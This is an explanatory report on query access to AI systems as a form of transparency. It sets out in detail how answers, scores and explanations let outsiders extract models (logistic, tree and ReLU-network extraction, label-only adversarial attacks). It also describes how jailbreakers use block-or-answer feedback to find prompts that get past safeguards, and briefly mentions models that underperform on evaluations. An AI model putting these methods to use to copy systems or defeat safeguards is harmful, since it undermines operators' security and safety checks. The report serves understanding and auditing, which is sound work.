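# Query access to AI systems for transparency, and its use to find jailbreaks and copy models

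## What is query access, and why is it offered as a form of transparency?

Query access is the ability to send inputs to an AI system and see its outputs, without seeing its code or its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output). People have query access when they type questions into a chatbot, and programmers have it when their software sends text to a company's model over the internet. Researchers use it when they submit pairs of near-identical job applications to a hiring tool to see whether a different name changes the result.

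Companies and researchers treat query access as a form of transparency because it lets outsiders check a system's behaviour for themselves while the operator keeps the weights on its own servers. But someone who collects enough of the system's answers learns where its decisions change, and can use that knowledge to copy the system, game its decisions or search for prompts that defeat its safeguards.

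### The system as a function

Mathematically, an AI system is a function that takes an input *x* and returns an output *Y*. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes access to the most powerful generative models this way. Commercial providers run the models on their own machines, and an outsider who submits *x* sees only *Y*. The output is usually a random draw from the many replies the model could give, so the same question can get different answers, and a careful user asks it more than once.

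Many systems make a decision, such as approve or decline, allow or block. Suppose a lender's system computes a score *s*(*x*) for each applicant *x* and approves those whose score is at least a threshold *t*. Applicants with *s*(*x*) = *t* lie on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the system's decision changes. If the lender considered only income and debt, the boundary would be a line on a chart of income against debt. A chatbot also has a boundary, between the requests it helps with and those it refuses, but nobody can draw it because the possible inputs include every text a person could write.

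### Kinds of answer

Answers differ in how much they reveal. The table below lists them from least to most informative, using the example of an imaginary loan system that has just rejected an applicant.

| Kind of answer | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|
| Label | "Declined" |
| Score | "Declined", with an estimated 12% risk of default |
| Free text | A written reply to whatever the applicant asked |
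| Explanation | The factors that counted most, such as high card balances |
| Reasoning summary | A short account of the steps the model went through before it decided |

Label-only feedback gives just the decision. Score feedback adds a number, such as a probability or a confidence. A service can supply both. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a tool that detects harmful text and images, describes a reply with a "flagged" field for the decision and a set of "category_scores". Developers can use the scores, for example, to choose which cases to send to a human reviewer. OpenAI says the tool is free to use.

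The order in the table is only rough. A paragraph-long refusal from a chatbot may reveal no more about the decision than the word "no", while a single number can show the asker whether the last small change to the input moved the result closer to the threshold. An accurate explanation reveals more, because it identifies a factor worth changing.

Reasoning summaries are the newest kind. Many recent language models produce text, called a reasoning trace, while working towards an answer. Providers often withhold it. Anthropic tells developers that they never see the raw trace and instead receive a summary or an empty field, depending on the settings. Outside testers would like to see more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the raw trace helps an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot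 do a task from one that refuses it or underperforms.

### Who asks, and how much they see

The public is the largest group that queries AI systems. Paying developers come next, and they usually query through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions automatically and in bulk. Some operators also grant vetted access, which is limited to people or organizations whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Researchers and auditors may get access this way. Regulators may have legal powers to ask for more.

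Access also varies in how much of the system it reveals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines levels of access, and its definitions were later used by Charnock and colleagues and by Tlaie and Farrell (2025) in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. With black-box access, a person designs inputs, sends them and studies the outputs. White-box access gives a person full access to the system, including the weights, the activations (the model's internal signals as it handles an input), the gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything between the two, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

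The labels cover a good deal of variety. Every user of the moderation tool sees its scores, yet a language model's word probabilities, which are also numbers returned with an answer, count as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues include under black-box access some privileges the public doesn't have, such as querying a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse, or one with its safety filters switched off. Two people with "black-box access" may therefore be testing quite different things. A member of the public tests the finished product, whose filters can mask what the underlying model can do.

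Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, classify groups by their level of access. In their scheme, users, outside researchers and civil society groups typically have black-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box access, and only the developer's own teams reliably have white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead treats the regulator as the typical black-box investigator. The two accounts are compatible, because the forensics paper describes a regulator who arrives after an incident and can get deeper access only if the company cooperates. It also uses "grey-box" differently, for someone who has the logs and settings of a deployed system but not the model's internals. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the outside evaluators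 who test leading models for dangerous capabilities are often restricted to black-box access.

### What a query shows that a document does not

In the older form of transparency, a developer publishes a description of the model, the results of its own tests and perhaps some account of the training data. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box". It includes information that no one can establish by querying the model, such as how the developer gathered its data or what its internal tests found.

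But developers decide what goes into the documents they publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and rarely lets a reader judge whether the result would hold elsewhere or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Query access solves part of this problem because the user chooses the input. A hospital can test a system on its own referral letters, and a Welsh speaker can test it in Welsh, whether or not the developer considered those cases.

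The answer also comes from the system as it runs today, including any filters and instructions around the model, whereas a test carried out before release goes out of date. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a system's input data and its users' habits both change after release, and that companies can engineer their products to do well on a known test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. An outsider's own questions are harder to prepare for, but Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who learns what the testers will ask can correct the behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

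Query access also suits the operator. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated and argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Vadlamani and colleagues write that black-box methods become more desirable as companies disclose less about their data and designs to stay ahead of competitors, because these are the methods outsiders can still use. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box testing can find dangerous capabilities while keeping the developer's security strong.

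So query access is a compromise that lets outsiders test the system while the operator keeps the valuable part private. This works only as long as the system's answers don't reveal that part.

### An everyday case: the credit-score simulator

Lenders in the United States rely heavily on credit scores, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The formula behind the best-known one, the FICO score, is a trade secret, but borrowers can still test how it responds to different actions. In a simulator that FICO (2016) introduced for consumers, a user picks one or more of up to 24 kinds of action, such as paying down a card or taking out a car loan, and sees the score the real formula would return, along with an explanation. This query access is much narrower than a chatbot's text box because users can only choose from a fixed menu.

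The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale (2014) had argued for such a tool out of fairness to the people being scored. They imagined a woman with a bill thirty days overdue, who could pay it now with an expensive payday loan or work overtime and pay it in forty days. If the delay would lower her score by five points, she can wait, but if it would lower it by a hundred, she may prefer the loan. She couldn't learn which from a general leaflet about credit scores, because the answer depends on her own record. FICO now promotes the idea in similar terms. When it launched a simulator for the scores used in mortgage lending in February 2026, it promised customers "greater transparency" and the chance to test scenarios without affecting their real scores (FICO, 2026). The results are estimates, and NerdWallet's *Use a Credit Score Simulator to Road-Test Financial Decisions* cautions that a real score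 may not change exactly as simulated.

There is some evidence that score feedback helps honest borrowers. NBER's *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019) summarises an experiment with more than 400,000 customers of a student-loan company, some of whom received regular emails reminding them that they could look up their score. Those borrowers were 0.7 percentage points, or 4%, less likely than the rest to have an account more than 30 days past due. They could only see their scores, which is less than a simulator offers. In a follow-up survey, they knew their own scores better but were no better at saying which behaviours raise or lower a score, so the benefit probably came from knowing their scores rather than from learning much about how scores are calculated.

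Users can learn the rule from a simulator, at least for cases close to their own. In May, FICO (2026) automated this process for mortgage professionals. A loan officer enters a target score or a budget, and the software works out which steps would get the borrower there. National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Expands Mortgage Simulator With Automated Credit Planning Tools* (2026) describes this as a replacement for manual trial and error, most useful for borrowers close to an approval or pricing threshold. The product is effectively searching for a small set of changes that would move the borrower across a decision boundary.

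Borrowers who raise their score by paying off debt really do become a better risk, so the lender has little to complain about. Other methods change the score without changing the risk. In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner studied one of these methods, which they call piggybacking. A person pays to become an "authorized user" on a stranger's old and well-kept card account, never receives the card, and acquires the account's history on their own credit record. The economists simulated the effect on a national sample of credit records and found that it could lift some borrowers into a better lending category, especially those with short or thin histories. It helped people with a bad recent record much less. Among subprime borrowers with two or more delinquencies in the previous two years, only 7.9% moved up to near-prime. These figures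 are close to an upper bound because the simulated account was unusually good. The study does not estimate how many people piggyback or connect the practice with score simulators.

Citron and Pasquale thought the fear of gaming was overdone in credit, because most of what goes into a score is hard to fake. Piggybacking was an exception, and FICO later gave piggybacked accounts less weight. Citron and Pasquale also conceded that an incidental sign of good credit loses its value once everyone knows about it. If people learned that four accounts was the ideal number, those desperate for a loan would arrange to have four. The simulator can't detect a user's motive, so it returns the same number to the woman with the overdue bill and to someone looking for the easiest way to appear reliable.

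### Copying, gaming and jailbreaks

The same holds for AI systems in general, where three uses of query access cause operators the most concern.

Query access makes model extraction possible, which means using a model's answers to build a copy of it or recover some of its parameters. The usual measure of success is fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. With language models, the main technique is distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is ordinary practice when the original's owner authorises it, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The disputes are about outsiders who do it without permission.

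The piggybackers are gaming the decision rule. People game a rule when they learn which features it rewards and change those features to get a better decision, whether or not they also change the quality the rule tries to measure. The study of such situations is called strategic classification.

The last use is the search for jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer built safeguards to prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. Some safeguards come from training the model itself to refuse. Others are safeguard classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and block harmful exchanges. It can be hard to tell which kind of safeguard stopped a request, because black-box access does not let anyone examine the classifiers separately from the rest of the system. But users can still see whether a request was blocked or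 answered, and a person searching for a jailbreak can use that result as a label to decide what to try next.

These uses require very different amounts of information about the system. A faithful copy has to match the original across a vast range of inputs. A loan applicant only needs to know how the decision would change for credit records similar to their own, and a jailbreaker may need only one input that gets past the model's safeguards.

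## How do the answers to queries reveal a model's decision boundary?

Suppose a lender decides with a logistic model, a common type of classifier that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. This one uses two features, income (*x*₁) and debt (*x*₂), both scaled so that 0 is the average applicant. It computes

*z* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5

and converts *z* into an estimated probability of repayment, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The numbers 2 and −1 are the weights, and −0.5 is the bias. The lender approves anyone whose *p* is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when *z* is at least 0. The decision boundary is therefore the straight line 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0.5.

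An outsider knows that the model is logistic but doesn't know the three numbers. How many queries the outsider needs to find the line depends on the kind of answer the lender gives.

### Three scores or about twenty labels

If the lender returns scores, the outsider can run the conversion backwards, since *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Three queries are enough.

| Query (income, debt) | Score | *z* | What the outsider learns |
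|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | The bias is −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | The income weight is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | The debt weight is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 |

The outsider now has the whole model and can compute the lender's score for any applicant without asking again.

With label-only feedback, the outsider has to search for the boundary. The lender declines (0, 0) and approves (1, 0), so the boundary lies between them. The outsider queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1024. This binary search converges on (0.25, 0), and another between (0, 1) and (1, 1) converges on (0.75, 1). Two points determine a line, so the outsider finds the boundary with about twenty queries, plus four to label the starting points.

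The copy made from labels is slightly worse than the one made from scores because small errors in the two points grow with distance. At a debt of 10 units, the copied line could be off by about 0.01. Labels also can't reveal the scale of the weights, however many are collected. A model with weights 4 and −2 and a bias of −1 has the same boundary as the lender's model and gives every applicant the same decision, but it gives the average applicant a score of 0.27 instead of 0.38. The scale matters to someone who wants the lender's risk estimates, but not to an applicant who only wants to be approved.

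### What an explanation adds

The simplest way to show which features counted most is to report the gradient, the score's sensitivity to each feature. At (0, 0) the gradient is (0.470, −0.235). In a logistic model the gradient equals the weights multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.235 here. Dividing the gradient by 0.235 gives the weights, 2 and −1, and the score then gives the bias. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that a gradient and a score at a single input are enough to identify a logistic model.

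A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. For the applicant at (0, 0), the nearest point on the boundary is (0.2, −0.1), meaning slightly more income and slightly less debt. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the step (0.2, −0.1), which is parallel to (2, −1), reveals the boundary's direction as well as a point on it. One such explanation can therefore replace twenty labels. If the lender also shows the applicant's score, the outsider can work out the scale, because only one scale gives 0.378 at (0, 0).

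This depends on how the lender measures "smallest". If it uses the sum of the changes to each feature instead of straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual is (0.25, 0), because a unit of income moves the total more than a unit of debt does. The outsider still gets a boundary point, but many lines through that point would have produced the same advice. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, proved that one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear boundary when the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. For measures that aren't smooth, such as the sum of changes, their method needs one more counterfactual than there are features. Advice to change a single feature is probably the easiest for an applicant to follow, and it also reveals less about the boundary.

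### From two features to many

A logistic model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, and each score supplies one equation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues note in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that *d* + 1 scores are necessary and sufficient, as long as no query duplicates information from the others. If the model returns only labels, the outsider needs *d* points on the decision boundary, and locating each to within a distance ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries.

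| Answers | Queries for *d* features | *d* = 2 | *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | *d* + 1 | 3 | 101 |
| Labels, with ε = 1/1024 | about *d* · log₂(1/ε) | 20 | 1,000 |
| Gradient with score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, sum of changes | up to *d* + 1 | 3 | 101 |

The label counts leave out the queries needed to find starting points. Labels and counterfactuals alone recover the boundary without the scale.

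Copying a logistic model takes few score queries in practice. Tramèr and colleagues trained such models on public datasets and copied them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the price Google then set for queries to customers' models, each copy would have cost less than ten cents, regardless of how much data the original was trained on. An outsider can also send all the score queries in one batch, whereas each query in a binary search depends on the previous answer.

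The arithmetic rests on several assumptions. The outsider must know the model's type and which features it uses, and must be free to submit any values for them. The scores must have enough digits, and the same query must always get the same answer. Operators can defend a model by deliberately breaking these last two conditions, as a later section discusses. Linear models also matter in practice. Otto and colleagues observe that banking rules favour them because they are easy to interpret.

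The assumption that the boundary is straight accounts for most of the reduction in queries. If the lender approves (1, 0) and declines (0, 0), it must also decline (−1, 0), because the three points lie on a straight line, which can't cross a straight boundary twice. Otto and colleagues worked out the full set of inputs whose labels can be inferred this way from any given collection of answers. Even someone who sees only the results of other people's queries can therefore predict decisions they haven't seen. A curved boundary allows no such inference, because it could bend back between any two checked points.

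### Membership queries and the cost of evasion

Computer scientists studied this kind of questioning long before companies sold access to models. In learning with membership queries, a learner chooses an input and asks whether it belongs to an unknown set. Milli and colleagues trace this framework to Dana Angluin's 1988 paper *Queries and Concept Learning*. The loan applicant asks a question of this type, where the set is everyone the lender would approve. Choosing the inputs lets the learner concentrate them near the boundary, as binary search does, instead of waiting for informative ones to appear among random examples.

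That framework measures how many questions it takes to learn the whole set, which a spammer doesn't need to do. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined a problem closer to the spammer's aim, which is to find a message that passes the filter and differs as little as possible from the ideal sales pitch. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it allows, and a penalty for every possible change. A class of filters is "ACRE learnable" (adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds the message with the lowest penalty that gets through, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the description lengths of the filter and the two starting messages. If the method only guarantees a message with at most *k* times the minimum penalty, the class is "ACRE *k*-learnable".

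Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are easy to evade in this sense. When the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, a method based on line searches can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost. It estimates each feature's weight from labels alone, then changes only the feature that moves the input furthest toward the boundary per unit of cost. In the loan example, with both features equally costly to change, the lowest-cost change is to raise income by 0.25. The counterfactual explanation gave the same point when the lender added up the changes, so such an explanation can give the applicant a solution that Lowd and Meek's spammer has to search for.

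Real spam filters mostly check whether a word is present, so a binary search has no intermediate values to test. Lowd and Meek showed that for linear classifiers with such yes-or-no features, even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a filter that is hard to reverse-engineer can still be easy to evade. If every change to a message counts equally, an efficient method they found is guaranteed to get a message past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

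Lowd and Meek tested the method on two types of filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with a simulated spammer adding or removing words from a list. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the disguised messages were within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a word that changed the decision, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected a spammer with some knowledge of the field to need far fewer queries.

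### Following a curved boundary

The boundary of an image classifier curves through a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. Researchers who probed these classifiers in the late 2010s looked for the part of the boundary closest to a single image instead of trying to map all of it. They wanted to make an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged to a person but that the classifier gets wrong.

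*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that labels alone are enough to find the boundary. Its Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original image. It keeps a step only if the classifier is still wrong, so the image moves along the boundary and gradually comes to resemble the original. The method assumes that the boundary is roughly flat over short distances, in which case about half of the random sideways steps should keep the classifier wrong. If far fewer do, the method takes smaller steps.

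The Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found by the best methods with access to the model's internals, but it needed many more queries. Against ResNet-50, a standard image network, it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool, which could compute gradients directly, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. The Boundary Attack needed far fewer queries than that to find changes a person would barely notice. Brendel and colleagues also used it on two commercial services that recognise brands and celebrities. These were harder to fool, but for most of the images they tried, the altered version was nearly indistinguishable from the original.

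Even a discarded step shows which side of the boundary a point lies on. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the labels from all steps to estimate the boundary's direction. It first runs a binary search to reach the boundary. From there, it tries many small random steps, multiplies each by +1 if it lands on the desired side and −1 if it doesn't, and averages the results.

In the loan example, the outsider tries four small steps from the boundary point (0.25, 0). The steps towards more income and less debt lead to approval, and the steps towards less income and more debt lead to refusal. Reversing the signs of the refused steps makes all four point towards more income or less debt. Their average points along (1, −1), about 18 degrees away from the true direction, (2, −1). With more steps, taken in random directions, the average approaches the true direction. The outsider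 has then used only labels to recover what a gradient would have revealed about the boundary at that point.

HopSkipJump moves in the estimated direction, searches for the boundary again and makes a new estimate. It repeats these steps because each estimate is valid only near the point where it was made. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the estimate's error that grows with the size of the random steps, the number of dimensions and how quickly the gradient changes. For a linear function the gradient never changes, so this source of error disappears. Curvature therefore increases the number of queries needed, both by making each estimate less accurate and by making it out of date as soon as the search moves on.

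The improvement over the Boundary Attack was large when few queries were allowed. The table gives the median distance between the original and altered images (smaller is better for the attacker) for ResNet classifiers on two standard image collections, when any wrong label counted as a success.

| Image collection | Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
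| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet (larger images) | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Forcing the classifier to give one particular wrong label took considerably more queries. Chen and colleagues also point out that an operator could treat a burst of similar queries as a sign of fraud, so an attacker who needs fewer queries is harder to notice.

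*ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries further by comparing two directions without locating the boundary along either. It tests both at the same distance from the original image, and if only one changes the classifier's answer, that direction is better. HopSkipJump assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, and *PopSkipJump* (2021) extends it to classifiers whose answers vary at random.

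### Copying curved models from their explanations

An explanation may directly provide gradients that would otherwise have to be estimated from many queries. Milli and colleagues compared the two approaches by training copies of image classifiers, either on the classifiers' outputs alone or on outputs together with gradients. They call the output-only approach "membership queries", but the outputs were numerical, so these were score queries in this report's terms.

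For the simplest model, a single-layer network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, one query with a gradient revealed as much as 784 queries without. A copy of a more complex network for the same task reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For the same type of network on a harder set of colour photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000 queries. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, which makes the explanations easier to read, made practically no difference to the copying.

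The gap exists because a gradient contains one number for each input feature, while a score is a single number. Milli and colleagues quantified it for networks with one hidden layer of *h* units. Their method recovers such a network exactly with a number of gradient and score queries proportional to *h* log *h*, regardless of the number of input features *d*. With scores alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to *d* times *h*. When they published, explanation services of this kind were hypothetical, and the experiments measured what would leak if companies offered them. The next section covers deeper networks.

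Counterfactuals can also expose models whose boundary isn't a single straight line. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on a model's counterfactuals and got high fidelity with few queries, but without a guarantee that the copy was exact. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, provided that guarantee for decision trees and for random forests, which combine many trees. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether income is above a certain level, so its boundary consists of straight segments that meet at right angles. The 2025 method requests the counterfactual nearest to the centre of a region, splits the region where the counterfactual shows a change, and repeats this in each part. If a region contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision.

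On public datasets, the method copied trees exactly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact method by Tramèr and colleagues. But in the worst case, a tree takes many more queries to copy than a linear model. If a tree divides two features into a chessboard pattern, the outsider must check each of the 64 squares. The same pattern over ten features has more than a billion cells. The method also needs a service that always returns the nearest counterfactual and lets the user restrict the search to a chosen region, which is far more than a declined applicant gets in a letter.

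Many real counterfactuals aren't the nearest ones. A service may stop only when the model is, say, 60% confident in approval, so that the advice is safely past the boundary. In the loan example, the applicant at (0, 0) would then receive (0.362, −0.181) instead of (0.2, −0.1). *DualCF* (2022) addresses this by also asking for the counterfactual of that counterfactual. The service then stops when it is 60% confident in refusal, at (0.038, −0.019), and the midpoint between the two answers is (0.2, −0.1), which is on the boundary. For a linear model, this pair of answers is enough to build a copy that agrees with the original everywhere, but the proof does not extend to curved boundaries. Otto and colleagues studied a related safety margin, chosen so that small changes in an applicant's circumstances won't undo the approval. An outsider who knows the size of the margin needs only one extra label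 for each counterfactual.

Counterfactuals that overshoot the boundary can even help someone who trains a copy of the model instead of solving for the boundary. Khouna and colleagues tested two copy-training methods on decision trees and forests. Both worked better with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

A lender usually explains its decisions only to the people it turns down, and each of them sees only a few answers. *RECAST* (2026) points out that many different boundaries then fit the same answers, so nobody can determine which one is correct. At best, an outsider can build a copy that usually agrees with the lender. That may be good enough for an honest applicant. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) suggests that people could use such a copy to gauge their chances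 before formally applying, since an application can itself affect a credit score.

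## Can a model's parameters be recovered from its answers?

The lender's logistic model had three parameters, and three scores were enough to calculate them all. A neural network has thousands or billions of parameters arranged in layers. Whether an outsider can recover them depends on the kind of network, the kind of answer it gives and what counts as recovery.

### Parameters, fidelity and accuracy

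The strictest goal is to recover the exact parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains that answers alone can't achieve this for many kinds of network. Most research concerns networks of ReLU neurons ("rectified linear units"). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one neuron computes max(2*x* + 1, 0) and the next layer multiplies its output by 3, while another computes max(*x* + 0.5, 0) and the next layer multiplies its output by 6. Both contribute max(6*x* + 3, 0), so no query can tell them apart. Queries also can't reveal the order of the neurons within a layer.

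An outsider can at best build a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original for every input. The copy's parameters may still differ from the original's in ways that never affect the output, and researchers who say they have recovered a network's parameters are setting those differences aside.

High fidelity is a weaker goal, because the copy has to match the original only on the inputs its maker cares about, such as ordinary photographs. Equal accuracy is weaker still, because the copy only has to be right as often as the original. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of images if they never make mistakes on the same ones. Accuracy is enough for a competitor who wants a product to sell, but someone who wants a private copy for practicing attacks needs fidelity, because the attacks exploit the original's mistakes.

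Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks are practically impossible to copy exactly. A designer can build a small network whose output is zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which an outsider can find only by luck. With 30 neurons per layer and 256 possible values for each input, as in ordinary image pixels, the search can take on the order of 256¹⁰ (about 10²⁴) queries. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but any efficient copying method can work only if the rare case is excluded.

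### Commercial prediction services in 2016

By 2016, Amazon and the company BigML were letting customers train models on their own data and query them over the internet. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on both services, then copied them through the query interface. Again, the copies matched the originals on every test.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
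|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

The researchers recovered the logistic models by solving equations, as described in the previous section. A decision tree has no such equations, but BigML returned a confidence value with each decision, and this value usually differed from one branch of the tree to another. The researchers could therefore change one feature at a time and use the confidence value to see whether the input had moved to a new branch.

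They also tested the obvious defense, hiding the confidence values. For several types of model, methods that used only the predicted labels still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### How one neuron shows itself

Tramèr and colleagues also copied small neural networks closely, but recovering the weights of deeper ones called for another approach. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the task as codebreaking. A ReLU network, like many ciphers, alternates linear steps with simple nonlinear ones, and its weights correspond to the cipher's secret key. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that stay secure when an attacker chooses the messages to encrypt. Neural network designers aim for accuracy, so they have no reason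 to expect this kind of security.

The method relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. As the input moves, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. The rate then changes abruptly, and two linear pieces meet at that point.

Suppose the lender's formula is now a single neuron inside a larger network. It computes max(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5, 0), and the network multiplies the result by 3 and adds it to the rest of the score. An outsider who sees precise scores varies the inputs along a straight line until the score's slope suddenly changes, then measures the size of that change in different directions. The change is 3 × |2| = 6 towards more income and 3 × |−1| = 3 towards more debt. The rest of the network is linear around that point, so it doesn't affect these numbers.

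The income weight is therefore twice the size of the debt weight. To check whether the weights have the same sign, the outsider increases income and debt together. The slope changes by 3 × |2 − 1| = 3. It would have changed by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they must have opposite signs. The outsider now knows the weights up to a common multiple, and the position of the join gives the bias.

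The join's location and the changes in slope don't determine which side of the join the neuron is active on. A neuron that computes max(−2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.5, 0) has the same join and causes the same changes in slope, but it is active on the other side. Researchers call this missing bit the neuron's sign.

Once the outsider has the whole first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat that output as the input to the second layer. The second layer's joins are bent when plotted against the network's input but straight when plotted against the first layer's output, so the same measurements work again, and the outsider can continue layer by layer. But they have less control at each step, because a ReLU layer can't output negative numbers and many useful test values are out of reach.

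Carlini and colleagues used this method to copy a digit-recognising network with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters. It took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 3 parts in 100 million. Deeper networks were harder to copy because, in general, the method had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

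Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, avoided this search. They change the input slightly, in a direction chosen to affect the target neuron much more than its neighbours. The change passes through to the output if the neuron is active, but the ReLU blocks it if the neuron is inactive. They compare the effect on the two sides of a join, where the neuron switches between active and inactive. Doing this at about 200 points was enough to determine the sign of nearly any neuron, and they used a separate technique for the last hidden layer. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, the method found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

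That experiment started from weights that were already known except for their signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that nobody could obtain those weights beyond the third layer, because the step that recovers them failed there. They traced the failure to two causes. Sometimes the measurements didn't contain enough independent information to determine a neuron's weights, and sometimes the method mistook a neuron in a deeper layer for one in the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, they ran the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

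### Working from labels alone

Joins are much harder to find when the network returns only a label. An outsider can cross one without noticing, because the label is "dog" on both sides. The label changes only at the decision boundary, and crossing that boundary doesn't require any neuron to switch.

The decision boundary is flat within each linear piece of the network and usually bends where it crosses a join between pieces. An outsider can therefore follow the boundary until it bends and learn about a neuron from the angle.

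Yi Chen and colleagues presented the first attack of this kind at the Asiacrypt conference in 2024. It still had to guess the signs, and they demonstrated it on networks with no more than four hidden neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), replaces the guessing with a majority vote over repeated trials. Each trial starts at a bend and follows the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the target neuron is active, because its output adds to the changes reaching later layers. The tendency can be weak, and if the next bend comes sooner on the active side only 55% of the time, it takes about 1,000 trials to be 99% confident of the sign.

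They tested the method on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The test showed that each step could work on a network of that size, but it wasn't an attack from the outside. The software calculated the boundary's direction from the network's own weights instead of estimating it with queries, and assumed that all earlier layers had been copied perfectly. It also skipped sorting the bends by neuron, which the researchers said would take weeks if done naively.

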